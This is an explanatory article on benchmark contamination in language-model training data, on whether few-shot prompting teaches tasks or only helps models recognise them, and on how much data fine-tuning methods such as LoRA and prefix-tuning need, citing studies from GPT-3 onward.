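A translated test question shares no 13-gram with the original, and a well-paraphrased one may not either. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish that data. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a program for the same job with different wording and variable names. The researchers found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. GPT-3's 13-gram rule would have removed 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates and 6.09% of the CodeForces ones. Seven published or standard filters together removed 0.57% and 10.87%, respectively.

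It is less clear how much disguised copies raise scores. In the MATH experiment, about 100 copies were enough for the models to recite most of the solutions, but their scores dropped to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. By contrast, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found that gains carried over to paraphrased questions in larger models. Singh fine-tuned two copies each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, giving each copy the private facts needed to answer a different half of a new set of coding questions. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original questions and by 3.2 to 10.3 on paraphrased ones.

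The two results are compatible. A model that recites a long solution has to get every step in order, and a change in the question can make it go wrong at the start. Singh's models only had to remember which of four options went with a given key. They also saw each training record 32 times, so the experiment is weak evidence about a question that appears once on an obscure web page.

Word matching also does not detect whether a model was trained on the documents used to write the test questions. Only 1% of Natural Questions was dirty, but its answers come from Wikipedia, which was in GPT-3's training data and not in GPT-2's. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat this as a separate type of contamination that keeping the test private does not prevent. They add that prior access counts as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score without using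 the ability the test is meant to measure. By that standard, training on Wikipedia is fair preparation for a test of stored knowledge.

### Freshly written questions

A more direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. When other people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-2 served as a control because it predates GSM8K and so cannot have been trained on it. It scored about the same on both sets, but it is probably a weak control because it can solve very few such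 problems.

The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of them, so it had learned some arithmetic reasoning as well as some answers. The strongest models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think these models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They note that Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and that its developers are unlikely to have removed test questions from the training data for that model alone.

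### Contamination in current training data

Questions from the tests in the GPT-3 paper have become more common in training data since 2020. Xu and colleagues counted a question as dirty if at least 80% of its 50-character sequences occurred in a given collection of text. For ARC Challenge, a school science test, 1.4% of questions were dirty in the Pile, an open training collection from 2020, and 32.6% in DCLM-baseline, a larger one with text up to 2022. In DCLM-baseline, the share was 18.4% for CoQA, 27.7% for MMLU and 40.1% for SQuAD, while HellaSwag had none. The correct answer appeared along with the question in 82.6% of the dirty cases in DCLM-baseline. These figures don't measure the effect on any model's score, but a new model's result on ARC Challenge is harder to interpret than GPT-3's was.

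Coding tests have had the same problem. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in public software, and for a year and a half it was the standard test for coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the test "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised some of the original fixes. On SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. Models improved greatly in that time, so much of the rise is surely real, but the pass rate alone doesn't show how much.

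Models that can use tools may also find answers during the test, for example in a program's version history, and no search of the training data would detect that. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset, much as Brown and colleagues did in 2020. Few developers report this much. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers review 41 model reports and evaluation papers, and none of the documents addressed all five types of contamination in the team's classification.

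Tests can stop being useful for reasons other than leakage. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examines no longer separate models well. Benchmarks curated by experts held up better, but whether the test data were public made no difference.

### Overlap between a dataset's own halves

Contamination can favour fine-tuned models too. Radford and colleagues found that, on average, 5.9% of the 8-grams in the next-word test sets also appeared in the same datasets' training sets, while 3.2% appeared in WebText. For One Billion Word the figures were 13.2% and 3.75%, so the specialised systems that beat GPT-2 there had trained on more of the test text than GPT-2 had. One article in WikiText-103's 60-article test set was also in its training set.

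A fine-tuned model can gain from its training examples even if none of them reappears in the test. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, using worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to 87.3%. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at 28%, but this is weak evidence that the gain doesn't transfer, because the model was already close to guessing on those puzzles. Fine-tuning the same way on half of MBPP raised accuracy on the other half by only 2.4 points.

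*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts two random halves of one benchmark as contaminating each other. By that strict definition, almost every fine-tuned score that Brown and colleagues compare with GPT-3's is contaminated. This matters to someone who treats a fine-tuned model's benchmark score as a measure of general reasoning or reading ability, but not to a company that fine-tunes a model to sort its own emails, since next month's emails will resemble the ones it labelled.

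## What the examples in a prompt do

Demonstrations raised GPT-3's scores on most tasks, but a higher score doesn't show how they helped. When asked to remove symbols inserted into a word, GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction and 67% of the time with a hundred solved examples. It may have learned how to do the puzzle from the examples, or it may already have had most of the skill from pretraining and used the examples only to identify the task.

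*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls these possibilities task learning and task recognition. If a prompt listed eight film reviews and, separately, their eight "positive" or "negative" labels, without showing which label belonged to which review, a reader could still guess that the task is to judge the reviewer's opinion. Task recognition covers whatever a model can do with that much information. Task learning is the use of the pairing between each input and its label.

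The distinction matters for the claim that GPT-3 generalises from a single prompt. If examples only identify a task, GPT-3 did its generalising in pretraining, and a prompt can only bring out abilities it already has. If GPT-3 learns from the examples, it can also pick up a rule that appears on no web page, such as one company's private codes for sorting complaints.

### Evidence for learning in the GPT-3 paper

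Brown and colleagues took the gains on the word puzzles as a sign of real learning, since such artificial tasks are unlikely to occur in web text. They could not be certain, but when they searched the training data for pairs like "alaok = koala", they found mostly palindromes such as "kayak = kayak". They also searched for the three-digit problems in their arithmetic test and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, so GPT-3 was not reciting answers. But it could have learned a method from the many other arithmetic problems on the web, and these searches can't rule that out.

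Another experiment used invented words. The prompt defined "to do a farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a little sister who "started doing these crazy farduddles". The meaning can only have come from the prompt. GPT-3 could still have learned how to use a newly defined word during pretraining, since textbooks and glossaries contain many definitions followed by examples. Brown and colleagues printed a handful of these sentences and did not score them.

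Brown and colleagues do not choose between the two accounts in general, although their title calls language models "few-shot learners". They describe a range of cases. At one end, the model has seen the same kind of examples in pretraining. In the middle, it knows the task in a different format, and at the other end it learns a skill entirely from the prompt. They place translation near the pretraining end and the word puzzles and invented words near the other.

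GPT-3's failure to reverse words fits better with the idea that examples help it recognize a task it can already do than with the idea that they teach it a new one. Reversal is as simple a rule as any in the set, yet GPT-3 did not learn it from a hundred examples. Examples helped most with puzzles that GPT-3 could sometimes solve without them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the way GPT-3 splits words into tokens may make reversal unusually hard to learn by any method.

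### Fifty examples of addition

nostalgebraist (2020), the blogger who wrote *gpt 3 a disappointing paper*, finds the arithmetic tests especially hard to interpret. Suppose GPT-3 really computes its answers. It may have picked up ordinary arithmetic from text, in which case the examples should hardly matter. Nobody who can add needs 50 solved sums to find out that the task is addition, and after 49 of them the fiftieth rules out only trick systems that look like addition 98% of the time. Or GPT-3 may have a general ability to infer the rules of any formal system from examples. Then the examples would matter a great deal, but that would be an astonishing ability for a language model, and Brown and colleagues did not claim it.

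GPT-3's scores on two-digit addition support the first half of this argument, since one example was enough. Four-digit addition fits less well, because accuracy nearly doubled between one example and fifty, though the operation was obvious long before the fiftieth. In a later essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist makes a point that might explain this. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text as its writer would, mistakes included, so the model has to estimate how reliable the writer is. Fifty correct sums are good evidence of a careful writer. On this explanation, the later examples would also work through recognition, but this is a guess, and the GPT-3 paper has no experiment that would test it.

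Several commenters under the 2020 post drew the opposite conclusion. One argued that because the parameters don't change between the zero-shot and few-shot tests, the whole gain must come from pattern recognition while the model reads the prompt, so GPT-3 must be able to detect and repeat arbitrary patterns. This doesn't follow, because a model would also recognise a familiar task while reading the prompt. Another commenter thought general reasoning was the simplest explanation for GPT-3's results on arithmetic, analogies and invented words taken together.

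In reply, nostalgebraist proposed testing GPT-3 on fake arithmetic, where the symbols have non-standard meanings. A commenter sketched a prompt with an invented operation "@" and examples like 3@7 = 8. Knowing ordinary arithmetic would not help, so success would be strong evidence that the model had learned the task from the examples. Failure would be weaker evidence against this because, as another commenter pointed out, plenty of people would fail too.

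Nostalgebraist later stood by the claim that describing few-shot prompting as "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion, but withdrew some of the post's other claims. Calling the GPT-3 paper about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable in 2020 was "just wrong", and the claim that big models are fundamentally like small ones had been too confident, though nostalgebraist still believed it. Nostalgebraist had also treated few-shot tests as a way to study the model and missed that OpenAI meant prompting as a practical method. The 2021 essay also has corrections, including a note that performance on two tasks in a large benchmark project had jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters, whereas the essay had described improvement as gradual. None of these corrections affects the argument about addition.

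### Better wording instead of more examples

Translation is the hardest task to explain as learning from the examples in a prompt. A few dozen sentence pairs contain only a tiny part of French vocabulary and grammar, so a model that translates well after reading them must have known French already. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested whether the examples were necessary. They gave OpenAI's Babbage and Curie models French sentences to translate into English. One prompt followed the GPT-3 paper's wording. A second only put "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. A third described a masterful French translator who "flawlessly translates the phrase". These are the BLEU scores for Curie, the larger model.

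| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

A prompt with only the two language names and no examples scored higher than the GPT-3 paper's format with ten examples. Adding ten examples to the language names raised the score by 0.1 points, while adding one lowered it by almost six. Reynolds and McDonell found in the output that the model sometimes treated a lone example as part of a continuing story and carried content from it into the translation. On the smaller Babbage model, the language names alone scored 23.5, slightly below the ten-example prompt's 25.1, and the translator prompt scored 26.5.

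These results don't show that wording can replace examples altogether. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run a 64-example prompt, and the GPT-3 paper's 64-example scores are higher than any of theirs. The paper reports 38.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model, which they took Curie to be, and 36.4 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which Curie probably was. When they reran the paper's one-example prompt, their scores were also below the published figures, by about seven points on Curie and ten on Babbage, and they could only guess why. They say that simple formatting changes improved many of the paper's worst zero-shot prompts, particularly for question answering, but they give numbers only for translation.

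A follow-up by a writer called janus, which nostalgebraist's 2021 essay summarises, examined how the zero-shot translations went wrong. Often GPT-3 had not attempted a translation and had produced a blank line or another French phrase. The BLEU score for a whole test set can be the same for a model that always translates badly and one that translates well half the time and does nothing the other half. The experiments suggested that the examples mainly made GPT-3 attempt the task more often. For translation, the popular claim is truer than the zero-shot scores in the GPT-3 paper suggest, because a well-chosen instruction alone raises the score most of the way to the few-shot result. But this shows that GPT-3 learned to translate in pretraining.

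### Random, reversed and meaningless labels

Randomizing the labels in the examples is a more direct way to separate learning from recognition. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and replaced every label with a random one from the possible labels, so an enthusiastic film review might be marked "negative". They tested six models, from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks, scoring each model in two ways. Random labels usually lowered the score by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, and most of the gain over a prompt without demonstrations remained.

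Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Swapping the labels for random English words lowered scores by another 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups that Min and colleagues tried. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Scores also barely rose beyond eight examples. So the models mostly used the examples to pick up the kind of input, the possible answers and the layout, which is close to the definition of task recognition. Min and colleagues conclude that language models do not learn new tasks from prompts if learning means capturing which input goes with which label, but that they do if learning includes adapting to format and style.

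This conclusion is too strong for some of the data. Under one scoring method, several models, including GPT-2, were close to guessing on many of the classification tasks, so bad labels could hardly lower their accuracy. GPT-3 was tested on only six of the 26 datasets. The averages also hide large exceptions, such as a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, on sorting financial news by sentiment.

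Reversed labels test more clearly than random ones whether a model follows the examples in its prompt. Random labels contain no rule, so a model can only fall back on what it knows, but consistently reversed labels contain a rule as clear as the true one. If the prompt marks all praise "negative" and all complaints "positive", a model that follows the examples should score below 50% against the true labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Google researchers ran this test with 16 examples per class. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later instruction-tuned OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed rule more than three-quarters of the time. None of the original GPT-3 models did this, including the one with 175 billion parameters, and their accuracy fell no lower than chance.

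The popular claim is about the original GPT-3, and a prompt with 32 consistent examples could not get that model to apply a simple rule that contradicted the usual meaning of two words. The examples did affect it, since its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but they only cancelled what it had learned in pretraining and did not replace it. Min and colleagues' random labels could not have revealed this difference.

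The Google researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection to the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, Google's PaLM stayed near guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters and scored well above it at 540 billion. Since these three models had the same training data, this is good evidence that size helps a model learn from the pairs. The comparison between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had not published the newer model's size and had trained it differently. Instruction tuning improved PaLM's accuracy with "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest model, but made the models less likely to follow reversed labels. With reversed labels, the ordinary PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never went below guessing.

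Open models from 2023 gave similar results. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that, averaged over 100 runs, reversing the labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse. Correct labels therefore contribute something in many models, so careful labeling is still worthwhile for a user with a few examples.

### Task recognition as Bayesian inference

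Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give a mathematical account of how examples can help without teaching anything new. They treat every document in the pretraining text as the product of a hidden concept, such as the pattern of a short biography, which goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. It does the same with a prompt:

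p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The integral adds up the predictions under all the concepts, each weighted by how probable the prompt makes that concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two concepts, one in which a nationality follows a name and one in which an occupation does. The nationality concept has a probability of 0.1 before any examples, and each example like "Albert Einstein was German" is ten times as probable under it as under the occupation concept. After "Marie Curie was", the word "Polish" has a probability of 0.6 under the nationality concept and 0.02 under the occupation concept.

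| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality pattern | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The probability of the right answer rises from 8% to 59%, much like a few-shot curve, although the model has learned nothing new about Marie Curie. The curve flattens once the examples have made clear which pattern applies. Min and colleagues saw the same flattening after eight examples.

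A few-shot prompt differs from ordinary text, because no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the prediction still converges on the best possible one, provided each example supplies more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away. Their proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt is one of those behind the pretraining text. On this account, GPT-3 can generalise from a prompt only within the family of tasks in its pretraining text. The larger that family, the weaker the restriction. If the pretraining text includes documents that set out a made-up rule and then apply it, such as puzzle books or game instructions, inferring the concept would look very much like learning a new rule.

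To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text with hidden concepts. The networks learned to use examples, but only when the text contained those concepts. Larger networks used the examples better than smaller ones even when both predicted the pretraining text equally well, which the theory does not explain. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average as samples of those predictions are added to the prompt. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a finding that real language models break this rule. Xie and colleagues' formula is therefore better read as an idealised picture of what examples do than as a description of what GPT-3 computes.

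### Prompts with hundreds of examples

If examples only identify the task, hundreds of them should work no better than a handful. GPT-3 was a poor model for testing this because its context window held only 2,048 tokens, which would leave two tokens each for 1,024 demonstrations. Later models can read much longer prompts, but according to *MachineLearningLM* (2025), ordinary language models struggle to learn from many examples on standard machine-learning prediction tasks, for which people usually train a statistical classifier.

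The remedy in that paper was more pretraining, on tasks generated from millions of random cause-and-effect models, with up to 1,024 examples in each prompt. Accuracy then rose steadily as the number of examples increased from 8 to 1,024. With hundreds of examples, it matched that of a random forest, a standard classifier, although the language model had not been trained on the test tasks. The model can't have seen randomly generated rules on the web, so this pretraining exercises task learning directly. Ordinary models needed it, which suggests that pretraining on text alone leaves task learning fairly weak, at least for problems of this type. The phrase "from a single prompt" is also quite a stretch here, since somebody has to collect a thousand labelled examples to write the prompt.

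### What the network computes

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that small Transformers have separate mechanisms for learning a task from the prompt and for recognising one. One mechanism collects statistics from the prompt about which tokens follow which. It is a more general form of the induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of a token. The other, the "task recognition head", condenses the whole prompt into a representation of the task. It can also handle new tasks if the network is large enough and its training tasks are varied enough, so recognising a task and generalising to a new one are less opposed than the 2020 debate assumed. Researchers have found induction heads in large language models, but not yet a circuit that recognises tasks.

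There is less direct evidence of recognition in full-sized language models. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) tested prompts with one example. One such prompt pairs "Germany" with "Berlin" and then asks about Japan, and the paper checked whether the model internally associated the label "Berlin" with the word "capital". The models recognised the task on some datasets and not on others. When a film review was labelled "negative", the association with "sentiment" was weak. One example is therefore enough to identify only some tasks, as GPT-3's uneven one-shot scores also suggest.

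Learning and recognition may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities at different stages of pretraining and found that models in which they competed more strongly used examples less well. Two small models, combined to draw on both abilities, outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters. A user may therefore be able to get better few-shot results without a larger model.

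How in-context learning works is still an open question, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). Much of the theory is about a far simpler problem than language. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each prompt contains pairs of input and output numbers that follow a linear rule, and the rule changes from prompt to prompt. For example, if the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the answer for 4 is 12. Transformers trained only on such prompts make predictions close to those of standard regression methods, so this kind of network can learn a rule from examples without changing its parameters. These results don't show that a model trained on web text does the same, and the original GPT-3's failure to follow reversed labels is a reason to doubt that it did so reliably.

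## What fine-tuning does and how much data it needs

Examples in a prompt can change a model's behavior only to a limited extent. For instance, the original GPT-3 did not follow the rule when the examples had reversed labels. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters. People often say that GPT-2 needs fine-tuning on a large amount of text from the relevant field and that GPT-3 needs no fine-tuning. Researchers have tested each of these claims.

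### From labelled examples to new parameters

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and a set of labelled examples, each an input x with its correct answer y. The training program runs an example through the model and adds up the penalties on the answer's tokens:

loss = − [log p_θ(y₁ | x) + log p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p_θ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

This is the penalty from pretraining, counted only on the answer. The model reads the input but pays nothing for failing to predict it.

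Suppose the input is "A man is playing a guitar. Question: the man is asleep. Yes or No?" and the model gives "Yes" a score of 1 and "No" a score of 0. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so if these were the only two tokens, "Yes" would get 0.73 and "No" 0.27. The right answer is "No", and the penalty is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The program then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the penalty changes with each number. For the score of a wrong token the rate equals the token's probability, here 0.73. For the right token it equals the probability minus 1, here −0.73. Each number then moves against its gradient:

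new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.5, the score of "Yes" falls to 0.63 and the score of "No" rises to 0.37. The probability of "No" is now 0.43 and the penalty is 0.84.

In a real model the parameters produce the scores, so the program traces the gradient back through every layer and adjusts each parameter by a tiny amount. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, used a learning rate of 0.00001 and went through as few as 16 examples 40 times. With more data, the program averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each update. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 392,000 examples. They used batches of 128 and went through the data twice, for about 6,100 updates.

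A large model can memorise a small training set, so its loss on those examples keeps falling while its answers to new questions get worse. The usual safeguard is early stopping, which means scoring the model on a development set at intervals and ending training when the score stops improving. The development set needs labelled examples too. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained GPT-2 on as few as 50 examples, but each run also used a development set 30% as large, so a run with 50 training examples used 65 in total.

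### LoRA and a worked parameter count

Full fine-tuning of GPT-3 produces a second set of 175 billion parameters for every task, about 350 GB each. Hu and colleagues' method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction. Most of a Transformer's parameters sit in large matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the data passing through a layer. For a pretrained matrix W₀, LoRA uses

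W = W₀ + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Their product has the same shape as W₀, but every row of it is a mixture of the few rows of A. The number of those rows is the rank, r. B starts out as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. (The method also multiplies BA by a constant.)

In GPT-3 the attention matrices, which control what each position takes from earlier tokens, are 12,288 by 12,288. At rank 4, B and A each have 12,288 × 4 = 49,152 numbers. Hu and colleagues usually adapted the query and value matrices, two of the four attention matrices in each layer, and did not change the feed-forward part.

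| Part of one GPT-3 layer | Parameters | Trained by LoRA at rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | 150,994,944 | 98,304 |
| Value matrix | 150,994,944 | 98,304 |
| Key and output matrices | 301,989,888 | 0 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 1,207,959,552 | 0 |
| Whole layer | 1,811,939,328 | 196,608 |

LoRA trains one parameter for every 9,216 in each layer. Over all 96 layers, that is about 19 million trained parameters, or roughly 35 MB of storage per task. After training, a user can add the learned update BA to the original weights W₀ once and run the model at its normal speed.

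The correction can be even smaller. On MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, GPT-3 reached 91.3% with rank 1 and 91.4% with rank 64. When Hu and colleagues compared BA with W₀ in one of the middle layers, they found that the correction mostly strengthened directions that W₀ already contained but did not emphasise, by a factor of about 20. If that holds generally, fine-tuning on such tasks largely brings out what the model learned in pretraining, much as demonstrations seem to do, but more strongly. Hu and colleagues don't expect it to hold for every task. A model that had to work in a language missing from its pretraining would probably need a much larger change.

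### GPT-2 with fifty labelled examples

Li and Liang directly tested how much data GPT-2 needs. They gave it tables of facts about restaurants and asked for a description of each. One table lists The Eagle as a cheap Chinese coffee shop by the river, near Burger King, with an average customer rating. In preliminary experiments, written instructions for this kind of task worked with GPT-3 but failed with GPT-2, as the popular account predicts.

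They then trained GPT-2 on 50, 100, 200 or 500 tables with descriptions, using either ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters or their own method, prefix-tuning. Prefix-tuning freezes the model and trains a short series of vectors placed in front of the input, like a prompt made of numbers instead of words. After 50 examples, the prefix-tuned model wrote "The Eagle is a cheap Chinese coffee shop located near Burger King." The sentence is fluent and correct but leaves out the rating and the riverside location. The fully fine-tuned model also left things out, and with 100 or 200 examples it gave the shop a low rating that the table did not support. With 500, it got the rating right. On average, across ten models at each data size, prefix-tuning scored 2.9 BLEU points higher than fine-tuning, and the gap shrank as the data grew.

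The descriptions average about 23 words, so 50 of them contain little more than 1,000 words and 500 contain about 11,000, which is small for a domain corpus. But restaurant tables are an easy case, with eight possible fields and one subject. On WebNLG, a similar task with 22,000 examples, a fully fine-tuned medium-sized GPT-2 scored 64.2 BLEU on the kinds of subject it had trained on and 27.7 on new kinds. With prefix-tuning the drop was smaller, from 62.9 to 45.6. Li and Liang left GPT-2 out of their news summarisation tests because, even after fine-tuning, it still did much worse than BART, a model that reads its input in both directions.

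Edwards, Ushio and colleagues (2021), in *Guiding Generative Language Models for Data Augmentation in Few-Shot Text Classification*, compared training GPT-2 on a small labelled set with training it on a larger unlabelled one. They had only five or ten labelled examples of each text category and used GPT-2 to write more. One version of GPT-2 had only its pretraining. A second had domain training on the dataset's whole training set with the labels removed. The third used a separate copy of GPT-2 for each category, trained on that category's labelled texts. They then trained fastText, a simple classifier, on the real and generated texts together. These are its F1 scores on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts that they grouped into six topics.

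| Source of the extra posts | 5 real + 5 generated per topic | 10 real + 20 generated per topic |
|---|---|---|
| No extra posts | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-2, pretraining only | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2, domain training on unlabelled posts | 52.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-2, one copy per topic | 60.9 | 63.7 |

The domain-trained GPT-2 did slightly worse than the one with no further training, and with ten real posts per topic, adding generated posts from either model made the results worse. Edwards and colleagues explain that GPT-2 often strayed from the category it was supposed to imitate, so those new examples had the wrong label. A copy fine-tuned only on posts about one topic was less likely to stray. The five generated posts per topic helped about as much as five more real ones, which gave a score of 60.1.

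The pattern was weaker on single sentences from Welsh reports about serious safeguarding incidents. There, the domain-trained version did about as well as the separate copies, and starting examples helped little when chosen at random but more when chosen by experts. The scores are also for fastText's classifications, so they measure how well GPT-2 writes text in a category, not how well it would classify texts itself. Still, although GPT-2 could also use the extra unlabelled text, the improvement came from the labels.

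### A climate-paper contest between GPT-2 and GPT-3

One small project matches the popular contrast almost exactly, with GPT-2 trained on a domain corpus and GPT-3 only prompted. In *Comparing GPT-3 With Fine-Tuned GPT-2 Models*, Yadav, Peltner and colleagues used 148 papers on climate change from EconStor, an open archive of economics papers. They trained one copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on the abstracts and another on the full texts. They compared both with ada, the smallest GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered. Each model received a prompt with one or two solved examples and wrote a one-sentence summary of each of five new abstracts. Four people rated the summaries from 0 to 3 and clearly preferred GPT-3's.

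This result compares two prompted models of different size and pretraining, so it doesn't show that prompting works better than fine-tuning. By the definitions used here, GPT-2 had domain training but no fine-tuning, because the domain training text consisted of abstracts or papers without their one-sentence summaries. Both models were given the task only in the prompt. Ada probably had about three times as many parameters as this GPT-2. The project also didn't test a GPT-2 without the domain training, so it is unclear whether the climate papers improved its performance, worsened it or had no effect.

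The test also used only five abstracts. If two models were equally good, one of them would still win on all five by luck one time in 16. The automatic scores add little evidence because they measured how many words a summary shared with the abstract itself, which favors summaries that are longer or copy whole phrases.

Two of the project's findings are more useful, though only as hints. GPT-2 did better after training on the abstracts than on the far longer full texts, which still contained tables and page breaks from the original PDFs. Yadav and colleagues also asked domain-trained GPT-2 models questions about climate change and judged perhaps 10% of the answers somewhat usable. One answer cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and described the Earth's surface becoming 1,450 times hotter than the sun's. The model had reproduced the style of the papers but not their facts. Writing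 a summary for each of the 148 abstracts would have given the project a labelled dataset within the size range that Li and Liang tried, and a fairer test of what GPT-2 could learn.

### GPT-3 before and after fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that fine-tuning improves GPT-3, which had only been a forecast in 2020. On MNLI, where guessing scores 33%, GPT-3 got 40.6% with six demonstrations and 89.5% after fine-tuning. On RTE, a much smaller test of the same kind with two possible answers, its score rose from 69.0% to 85.4%.

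These gaps are somewhat too wide. The 69.0% for RTE is GPT-3's score on the test set, while the fine-tuned figure is for the development set, where Brown and colleagues measured 72.9% for GPT-3. On the development set, the gain from fine-tuning is 12.5 points instead of 16.4. On MNLI, six demonstrations used only a small part of GPT-3's context window, and a better prompt might have scored higher. A large gap would probably have remained, since GPT-3 stayed close to guessing on the harder ANLI test even with 50 demonstrations.

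Hu and colleagues also varied the number of labelled examples. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on MNLI in percent.

| Method | 100 examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 392,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 60.2 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| LoRA | 63.8 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 91.7 |
| Prefix-tuning | 48.3 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 89.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 1,000 examples, and the next 391,000 added four to seven points. Prefix-tuning did worst with 100 examples here, although it had beaten full fine-tuning in generating restaurant descriptions with GPT-2, so neither method is always the better choice for small datasets.

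Model size made little difference when models were fine-tuned on the full MNLI dataset. RoBERTa-large, a descendant of Google's BERT with 355 million parameters, scored 90.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-3, with about 500 times as many parameters, scored 89.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91.7% with LoRA. The RoBERTa score also covers a second set of test sentences, so a gap of a point either way means little.

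### Thirty-two examples, prompted or trained

Comparing a GPT-3 fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with one prompted with six measures the effect of extra labelled examples as much as the effect of fine-tuning. A fair comparison gives both methods the same few examples. Schick and Schütze (2020) did this on SuperGLUE in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, within months of the GPT-3 paper, using 32 labelled examples for each task.

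The method in "It's Not Just Size That Matters" rewrites each task as a sentence with a gap. To decide whether a restaurant review is positive, the model fills the gap in "It was ___" after the review, where "great" means positive and "terrible" means negative. The method trains three copies of a model for each of several such wordings, uses the copies together to label up to 20,000 unlabelled examples, and trains a final model on those examples. The base model was ALBERT, which has 223 million parameters and reads in both directions. It averaged 74.0 on the SuperGLUE test set, and 75.4 in a version that repeated the labelling step, compared with GPT-3's 71.8.

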